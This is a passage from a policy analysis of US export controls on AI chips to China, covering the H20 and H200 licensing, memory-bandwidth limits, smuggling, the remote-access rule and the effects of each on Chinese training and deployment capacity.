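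Training on H20s was expensive but possible. The hypothetical run of 10^26 operations, which needed 37,000 to 86,000 H100s for three months, would need about 250,000 to 575,000 H20s. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated that China already had about a million H20s and reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 1.3 million more, for over $16 billion. It inferred from Tencent's own account of one of its large models that the company had probably already trained it on H20s.

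### The ban on the H20 and its return

The Institute for Progress wanted the government to stop the H20 order and found a legal basis that didn't depend on the chip's specifications. Another American rule forbids sending even fairly weak chips to a Chinese site if they will form a supercomputer above a set size. The institute calculated that the buyers could have obeyed this rule only by spreading the chips over about 500 data centres, each with fewer than 2,700 chips.

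Shortly afterwards Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. This was the first American restriction on whole AI chips based on memory, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) had already restricted high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. The licence requirement mainly constrained the writing of output, and it came about a year after H20s had begun to reach China in quantity.

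The ban lasted about four months, until the administration agreed in August 2025 to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying the chip, and in December IFP described the approved quantities as limited. By that point, much of the restriction on Chinese inference came from the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to use domestic chips.

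### The January 2026 rule

The next rule was the first to set a numerical limit on memory bandwidth for finished chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to sell a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. They presume denial for chips that reach either limit. The limits are just above the specifications of the best chip the bureau meant to allow, AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. A licence also depends on conditions such as a cap on volume.

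The rule's main effect was to loosen the limits on training, although it appears to give inference more weight than earlier rules did. The H200 has 6.7 times the arithmetic speed of the H20 but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. A laboratory that could buy H200s instead of H20s would need about a seventh as many chips for a training run. Its AI agents would generate text perhaps a fifth faster and have more memory for stored results.

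How much restriction is left depends on the number length used to compare chips. TPP takes a chip's best result at any number length. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips can't, and this raises their TPP. By this measure, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the best Blackwell chip offers 3.5 times the TPP of an H200, and about 2.6 times as much for the same money. IFP compared the two at 8 bits because it knew of no company that used 4-bit arithmetic for large training runs. It estimated that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to match an American training cluster for about 50% more money.

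The number format used to calculate total processing performance (TPP) also determines which chips the rule excludes. Nvidia had proposed the B30A, a version of Blackwell for China with about half the speed of the full chip. Its TPP is around 28,000 with 4-bit numbers, which is over the limit, but would be roughly 20,000 with 8-bit numbers, which is under it. Its memory bandwidth is well below the cap.

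The bureau requires exporters to report link speed and memory size, and an independent laboratory to check them, but it limits neither. A chip designer could therefore add a great deal of memory and still qualify for review. The cap on memory bandwidth also has a gap, because it counts only traffic between the processor and separate memory chips. Some inference chips, such as the American company Groq's, keep the model in memory on the processor itself. Groq's first chip reads its own memory at 80 terabytes a second, more than twelve times the cap, but almost none of that counts under the bureau's definition. Each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so a 70-gigabyte model needs more than 300 chips, joined by links whose speed the rule does not cap.

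### Why the two kinds of work are hard to separate

Reinforcement learning is the biggest difficulty for a rule aimed at training alone, because so much of it is inference. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 H800s, of which 800 generate attempts and 200 update the model. If it buys about 3,300 H20s, which are sold for inference, to generate the attempts instead, it can use all 1,000 H800s for updates and train five times as fast. The two groups of chips mostly exchange text and new versions of the model, so they don't need especially fast links between them. The Institute for Progress made the same objection to the H20.

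Model design can also affect which specifications limit inference. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. At 8 bits per parameter, the chips read about 37 gigabytes per token but must store 671, which takes at least seven H20s or nine H100s for the parameters alone. Each token then passes between chips several times, so memory size and link speed become important to inference for such models. The bureau dropped link speed in 2023 as a measure aimed at training.

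DeepSeek also found a way to shrink stored results by more than 90%. In the table's second row, with 8,000 tokens per user, this raises the H100's ceiling about tenfold but the H20's by less than half, because the H20's low arithmetic speed immediately becomes the limit. Somala likewise wrote that the method gives China more inference from its old chips while widening the gap between those chips and the best ones. Memory still limits inference on very long texts, but the H20 now outperforms the H100 only on texts of at least 50,000 tokens. DeepSeek's method therefore made the US limit on arithmetic speed more effective at restricting inference than it was when the bureau wrote it.

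Since then, chip designers have started to build chips for individual parts of inference. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a processor for reading very long inputs. It combines very high arithmetic speed with the cheaper memory found in gaming cards. Huawei announced two versions of its Ascend 950 the same month. The 950PR, for reading prompts and for recommendation systems, has 128 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes and reads it at 4 terabytes a second. Both use the same processor, with a TPP of about 8,000.

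The "DT" stands for decode and training, where decode means writing tokens. Huawei thus made one chip for both training and writing and another for reading, so the two chips are not split between training and inference. A limit on TPP would treat them identically. A limit on memory bandwidth set between 1.6 and 4 terabytes a second would allow the reading chip and block the one for writing and training.

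### Restricting one and sparing the other

The 2023 thresholds restricted training more than inference. Using the best chips it could buy, China needed almost seven times as many as an unrestricted buyer to do the same training, but it was at no disadvantage in generating long texts. A government that wants to slow a rival's research but still sell it chips can partly achieve this with such a rule. But training on weak chips mostly costs more money and electricity, which a state may be willing to spend. H20s were also used for some training, and the limit on arithmetic made it expensive to read text in bulk, an important part of inference for an intelligence agency.

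Cluster size separates training from inference better than chip design does, because scattered chips can run agents but are of little use for a large pre-training run. The supercomputer rule already works on this principle, and the remote access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 follows a similar one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the remote access rule requires a licence when a data centre abroad provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the bureau as aiming to keep such companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI).

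AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond by training at home and running inference abroad. If they do, the rule would make training harder by forcing it onto whatever chips China has, but leave much of their inference unaffected. The effect depends heavily on how strictly officials interpret "significant". To tell training from inference, officials would also need to know what happens inside foreign data centres, where a customer who rents many small blocks of chips for agents may be generating attempts for reinforcement learning, which is part of training.

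Rules about use have the same weakness. Under the January 2026 rule, a licence applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military use. If the buyer rents out computing, the applicant must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. These conditions address a real problem, since the PLA benefits from civilian companies' models, but an American exporter can't do much once a Chinese developer has published a model.

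A rule that restricts inference but not training is much harder to write than the reverse. Any chip that trains well also processes prompts quickly and generates text at least tolerably. A tight cap on memory bandwidth would slow text generation, but Huawei gave its training chip the faster memory, which suggests that the cap would hurt training too. The Institute for Progress proposed controlling inference chips by either limiting memory bandwidth or banning data-centre chips that carry restricted high-bandwidth memory. The ban would also stop nearly every good training chip, which its proponents would see as an advantage.

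A government worried mainly about a rival's fleet would therefore have to cap arithmetic speed to limit reading, memory bandwidth (including that of memory on the processor) to limit writing, and memory size to limit how many agents share a chip. Even then, a rival could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.

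## How controls on the number of chips affect training and deployment

A rival can make up for weak chips by using more of them, but only if it can get enough. Governments can also limit the number by capping sales, withholding the memory and machines a rival needs to make its own chips, pursuing smugglers, and stopping the rival from renting chips in other countries.

Suppose a country has 1 million AI chips and uses 200,000 to train its next model and the other 800,000 to run deployed models. If controls halve its stock to 500,000, it can still do the training run, but only 300,000 chips remain for deployment, a cut of 62.5%. If the training run needed 600,000 chips, the country could no longer do it.

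As long as a country protects its training run, its fleet shrinks by more than its stock does:

**share of fleet lost = share of all chips lost ÷ share of chips that were running the fleet**

A country that loses a tenth of its chips, but keeps the same number for training and research, can run 12.5% fewer agents if 80% of its chips were running agents, and 25% fewer if only 40% were. AI companies mostly spend more on research than on serving customers, so they are closer to the 40% case.

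A country at war might instead cancel the training run and use all 500,000 remaining chips to deploy its existing model, so its fleet would shrink by only 37.5%. Volume controls reduce deployment before training only if the government or the company prioritizes training.

Controls that leave a country with fewer chips probably make its next model worse, even if the final training run is as large as planned, because its laboratories test fewer ideas beforehand.

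The hypothetical country may not be able to keep training frontier models for long, either. Compute in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while Nvidia's data-centre chips have become about 1.6 times as fast each year. If a frontier run takes 200,000 of the newest chips now, a frontier run a year later would take more than 600,000 of next year's chips, or a million if the country had only this year's chips. On those trends, the country would fall behind the frontier about a year after its fleet shrinks. Final training runs may well grow more slowly, as GPT-5's relatively small run suggests.

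Controls on new purchases don't remove chips that a country already has. If its stock would otherwise have doubled in nine months, even a complete ban would take nine months to leave it with half the chips it would have had.

### American and Chinese totals

Published estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese compute differ by a factor of about forty. The table uses Heim's RAND article, Epoch AI's count of where compute has gone since 2022, and IFP's December 2025 study of H200 exports.

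| Source | What the figure covers | American compute for each unit of Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|
| Heim, in the text | National totals, round figure | 10 |
| Heim, in the chart | National totals | 6.4 |
| Epoch AI | Compute acquired since 2022 | 7 |
| IFP | Chips made in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling | 21 to 49 |
| IFP | Chips made in 2026, with unlimited H200 sales to China | 1.2 to 6.7 |

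Heim and Epoch AI counted the chips each country had accumulated, including the many China bought while sales were legal. IFP counted one year's new chips. Its range of 21 to 49 depends on whether American companies use Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic.

Combining the two kinds of estimate gives a rough idea of where the totals are heading. If the United States starts with 72 units of compute and China with 10, as in Epoch AI's shares, and the American stock doubles every nine months, the United States would add about 109 units in a year. Without exports or smuggling, China would add two to five units, and the American lead would widen from 7-fold to between 12-fold and 15-fold. With unlimited H200 sales, China would add between 16 and 91 units, and the lead would end the year between 1.8-fold and 6.9-fold. The 1.8-fold figure is an extreme case, since it assumes very high Chinese demand.

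Epoch AI's shares also give a rough count of chips. At the end of 2025, the world had 3.4 million Blackwells, which made up about 40% of its AI compute. If a Blackwell does about 2.4 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which the United States had about 15 million and China about 2 million.

The largest known training run used 5×10^26 operations, which would occupy between 185,000 and 430,000 H100s for three months. China could complete a run this size with either 2 million or 1 million H100s, but with 1 million it would have 55% to 64% fewer chips left for other work, which is close to the drop in the hypothetical example.

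No single Chinese company has close to 2 million chips, though. The AI Futures Project put DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced compute at barely 1%. That comes to about 200,000 H100s, just enough to meet the low estimate for that run. So a company can run out of chips for training well before its country does, unless the government makes companies pool their chips.

Counting chips by location can also be misleading, because chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia are counted as Malaysia's. Official figures don't include smuggled chips.

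### What China can make

Estimates of Huawei's output are hard to compare because some cover a year's production and others cover parts it already holds. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months earlier, officials had told CSIS that Huawei held more than 2 million processor dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Dies are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two of them, so 2 million dies were enough for a million chips.

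Both figures could be right. Kessler was describing one year's production, whereas the Taiwanese dies were a one-time stock that Huawei might have assembled over several years. Each 910C also contains two dies, so a forecast counted in dies is twice as large as the same forecast counted in finished chips, and some dies fail during assembly.

Chip counts also leave out quality. By IFP's figures, an H200 has about 32% more arithmetic speed than a 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. A million 910Cs would match about 760,000 H200s in arithmetic and 670,000 in memory bandwidth. IFP adds that software for the Chinese chips malfunctions more often, especially in large clusters, so the gap in training is probably wider.

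IFP estimated that China's chip output, measured by computing power instead of chip count, would be 1% to 4% of the United States' in 2025 and 1% to 2% in 2026. Chinese output was growing quickly, and IFP cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, the country's main chip manufacturer, would make about 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. American output was growing too, so China's share would not necessarily rise.

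American controls on memory and chipmaking equipment limit Chinese chip output. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and added chipmaking equipment to the agency's control list. The agency also claimed authority over some products that foreign companies make with American technology, because Chinese factories could otherwise have bought similar machines elsewhere.

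A chip needs both dies and memory, so whichever runs out first sets the number of chips:

**chips = the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)**

A manufacturer with 1.6 million good dies and 2.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can make only 300,000 chips if each chip needs two dies and eight stacks. The dies would be enough for 800,000 chips, so a million of them sit unused. More machines for making dies would not increase the number of finished chips.

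The manufacturer could instead make 600,000 chips with four stacks each, so that each chip has half the memory and half the memory speed. Its customers would then have twice the total arithmetic speed, which helps with training and with reading text. They could not write text any faster in total, because the number of memory stacks would be the same. So a shortage of dies hurts both training and deployment, while a shortage of HBM hurts deployment more than training, at least as long as the parameters still fit into the smaller memory.

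Controls on memory also take effect faster than controls on chipmaking equipment. A manufacturer that stockpiled foreign memory before December 2024 could keep building chips until the stockpile ran out, and then it depended on what Chinese memory makers could supply. A factory under equipment controls can keep using the machines it has. The controls mainly prevent it from adding production lines or moving to finer manufacturing processes, so their effect builds up over years.

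### Licensed sales of the H200

Although those controls limit what China can make, the January 2026 rule let it buy a much better chip than its own. According to the Federal Register, total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped for use in the United States. Exporters must also show that the orders won't take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.

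IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* put the cap at about 890,000 chips, assuming that American sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X were a little under 2 million the year before. It calculated that the full quota would raise China's processing power by over 250% relative to a projected baseline for 2026, which implies a baseline of at most about 356,000 H200s. That baseline must leave out most of the chips China already has, since these are equivalent to roughly 2 million H100s based on Epoch AI's shares. Relative to that stock, the full quota would still add about 45%.

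The quota would matter for training because a laboratory could concentrate the chips. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March 2026. For deployment, 890,000 H200s could run about 1.6 million to 3.8 million agents using the hypothetical model described earlier. IAPS also estimated that 100,000 H200s would let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million people a month, about as many as OpenAI reported serving.

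The cap is tied to American purchases of the H200, a chip that American buyers are already replacing. If they buy fewer H200s each year, the quota grows more slowly each year too, unless the bureau also approves a newer chip. A cap tied to total computing power would not slow for this reason.

Few H200 chips reached China at first, despite US approvals. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In late August, Stan reported that deliveries had begun but that Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from the country (2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, according to Betz (2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments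 despite US approval*).

The sales amount to 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, assuming a price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, or about a tenth of IAPS's estimate of the cap. They added only 4% or 5% to China's stock, but 80,000 H200s in one place would be about enough for one laboratory to do a training run of 10^26 operations in three months.

Nvidia then stopped the shipments, although the American rule still allowed the sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that she did not explain it or say whether it was permanent.

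It is unclear how much Beijing did to keep H200s out during the slow months. IFP noted in December 2025 that Chinese regulators had recently banned imports of two weaker Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX 6000D, apparently to help domestic suppliers, but had not restricted the H200. The $2.4 billion in sales means that Beijing let in at least some H200s. The United States also made H200s more expensive. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that Nvidia had to route them through American territory so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

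IFP and IAPS both warned against large sales and estimated how much China could receive. The licensing policy affected training and deployment much less than either organization expected because most of the quota went unused.

### Smuggled chips

In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China, so the unused quota doesn't mean that China went without good American chips.

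Much of the public evidence that servers reach China through other countries is a mismatch in trade records. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan lists an export to Malaysia and China lists an import from Taiwan. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

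The ratio of 75 is weaker evidence than it appears, because Taiwan's recorded direct shipments are so small that even a modest indirect trade produces a very large ratio, and because the trade category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore calculated the average price of servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia. It was $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs and about the price of one with eight Nvidia chips. They estimate that the trade visible in these statistics was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026.

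At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips. If all were Blackwells using 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the estimated total. The rest must have come in earlier years or by other routes. Nanos and colleagues think that re-exports from the United States are the largest source. They have private data that outsiders can't check, and SemiAnalysis sells such data to investors.

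The 1.5 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis counted for smuggled chips would power about 750,000 Blackwells, equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, or about 1.15 million actual H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's share implies that all of China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis's count covers nearly another year, which explains part of the discrepancy. But either Epoch AI already included many smuggled chips in its share, or China has noticeably more compute than the share implies.

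If the true number is even half of SemiAnalysis's estimate, smugglers have moved several hundred thousand chips, far more than the tens of thousands Amodei thought they could hide, and enforcement matters much more than he suggested.

The best-known case under investigation concerns Megaspeed, a company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres abroad. CyberScoop describes reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia totalled $12 billion, and that some of the chips may have gone on to China.

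Smuggled chips help training more than their total number suggests. Smugglers choose the newest chips because these sell for the highest prices, and a laboratory needs only 40,000 to 90,000 H100s for a training run of 10^26 operations. An extra 220,000 chips a year would be useful to a national fleet but would not transform it. By Epoch AI's estimates, which vary widely, those chips would run between 660,000 and 26 million agents. As long as text lengths are similar, the number of agents increases in proportion to the number of chips.

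Enforcing export controls raises chip prices in China before it reduces the number of chips there. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of Blackwell B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. Scarcer supply could explain the increase, but so could rising demand. Even if enforcement stopped all further smuggling, the chips already smuggled into China would keep running for years.

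### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that can't import chips can rent them, which was legal for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that selling computing over a network was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad did need a licence to obtain the chips, as the bureau confirmed in May 2026 in guidance covered by *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But another company could own the chips and rent them out.

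The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes much of the gap that let Chinese companies use advanced chips in data centres abroad. The rule covers exporters who know that their chips will go to a data centre abroad that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The bureau wrote that it wants to restrict computing at a level that could be used for "training or running" advanced models, so the rule explicitly targets deployment as well as training.

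Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, added up over one data centre or several linked ones. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The table shows how much an operator could provide just below the threshold.

| What 12 million TPP provides | Amount |
|---|---|
| H100 chips | about 760 |
| Chips of the best Blackwell type | about 217, or three racks of 72 |
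| Training in three months, on H100s | 1 to 2 × 10^24 operations, at most a fiftieth of a 10^26 run |
| Training on 100 billion tokens of another model's output | 5 to 12 days |
| Agents running at once, using the hypothetical model from earlier | about 1,400 to 3,200 |
| Chatbot users a month, at IAPS's rate for DeepSeek | about 6 million |

The threshold is low enough to stop any frontier training run at a single foreign site, but it still permits distillation if the Chinese company has a decent model to start from. It also permits running a few thousand agents, which is enough for a research group or a serious hacking campaign against a limited number of targets, but far too few for a national fleet.

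Chinese companies could spread their chips across many small data centres. Fifty unlinked sites, each just under the threshold, would hold 38,000 H100s in total, enough to run between 70,000 and 160,000 agents but of little use for a large pre-training run. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as ones networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole, so an operator would have to avoid networking the sites in this way. Agents can still run under that restriction, with each site serving its own users.

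This affects SemiAnalysis's prediction that Chinese laboratories will train at home and run inference abroad. They can run inference abroad only under licences, at many small sites, or for a use that the rule exempts. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media app. The same chips could run agents when fewer people are watching videos, and a data-centre owner might find it hard to tell. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

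The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements. The licence requirement is aimed more at smuggling than at rentals, and it took effect quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects.

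Some tightening had begun earlier. Downing reported in early November that Nvidia had set its cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. If one chip rents for $3 an hour, that would pay for about 480,000 chips for a year, or 120,000 for four years. If most of that business was Chinese, the loss equals between 6% and 24% of China's domestic stock, depending on how long the contracts ran and how fast the chips were. The rule could therefore cut Chinese fleets more than it cuts training, even though it restricts training at any one site more strictly.

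### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Many people in the American chip industry think limiting chip sales to China is a mistake, because the controls force China to build its own industry. Jensen Huang said on a podcast in April 2026, quoted by Technopolis News, that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". If Chinese laboratories buy Nvidia chips, they write software for them and stay reliant on American suppliers, and the revenue pays for American research. Washington can also still cut them off later. If they can't buy Nvidia chips, they buy from Huawei instead, and their engineers help Huawei fix its software.

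Some evidence supports this argument. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in November 2026, on Chinese compute, which few analysts would have expected in 2023. The halt in H200 shipments also illustrates the leverage. Unlike a Chinese laboratory that had bought from Huawei, one that had planned its next year around H200s would be short of chips.

IFP argues that sales of American chips to China would add to Huawei's output, not replace it. Chinese demand for AI chips exceeds what Chinese factories can make, so Huawei sells everything it produces either way. Beijing also orders its companies to buy domestic chips and restricts foreign ones in critical infrastructure. Its bans on the H20 and the RTX 6000D support this last point, because Washington was willing to license both chips. A government so set on self-reliance seems unlikely to give it up for a supply that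 Washington could stop at any time.

IFP's answer is strongest for the next few years, while Huang's argument concerns a longer period. To illustrate the disagreement, suppose China makes the equivalent of 300,000 H200s in the first year. Suppose also that its output doubles every year under strict controls, because its factories get all the orders and support they need, but grows by only 50% a year if the United States sells it 890,000 H200s a year.

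After three years, China has 2.1 million chips under strict controls and 4.1 million if sales are allowed. After four years, it has 4.5 million and 6 million. In the fifth year, it has more under strict controls, with 9.3 million against 8.4 million. If sales slow growth in Chinese chip production only from 100% a year to 80%, China doesn't have more chips under strict controls until the sixth year. If sales don't slow that growth at all, as IFP argues, China always has more chips with sales.

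A government that expects the decisive period to be the next three to five years, as Amodei does, has good reason to restrict sales even if Huang is right that restrictions speed up Chinese self-reliance. One that expects a contest of ten years or more should care a good deal about how much sales slow Huawei down, which nobody has measured well. The crossover comes later if American controls on memory and chipmaking equipment keep Chinese output from doubling every year, however many orders Huawei gets.

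IFP points out that the H200 and the Blackwell use much of the same memory, factory capacity and packaging. When these are scarce, each H200 made for China can mean fewer Blackwells for American customers. A sale that has this effect shifts the balance between the two countries' fleets by both the chips China gains and the chips the United States loses.

### The controls compared

The table shows how each control would affect a country in China's position. The times are rough estimates for the case where officials enforce each control reasonably well.

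| Control | Effect on training | Effect on fleet size | Time to bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume cap on licensed H200 sales | Weak, because even a tenth of the quota is about enough for a run of 10^26 operations | Strong when buyers would take more than the cap, but so far they have used only a small part of it | Months |
| Limits on high-bandwidth memory | Moderate, since makers can put fewer stacks on each chip | Strong, mainly on writing text | One to two years, once stockpiles run out |
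| Limits on chipmaking equipment | Moderate at first, then strong as training runs outgrow domestic supply | Strong, because they limit every domestic chip | Several years |
| Enforcement against smuggling | Strong for laboratories that rely on the newest American chips | Moderate, in proportion to the chips stopped | Months for new supply, years for chips already inside the country |
| Remote-access rule | Strong at any single site abroad, none on training at home | Strong for large rented fleets, weak for fleets spread over many small sites | About three months, though suppliers reacted within weeks |
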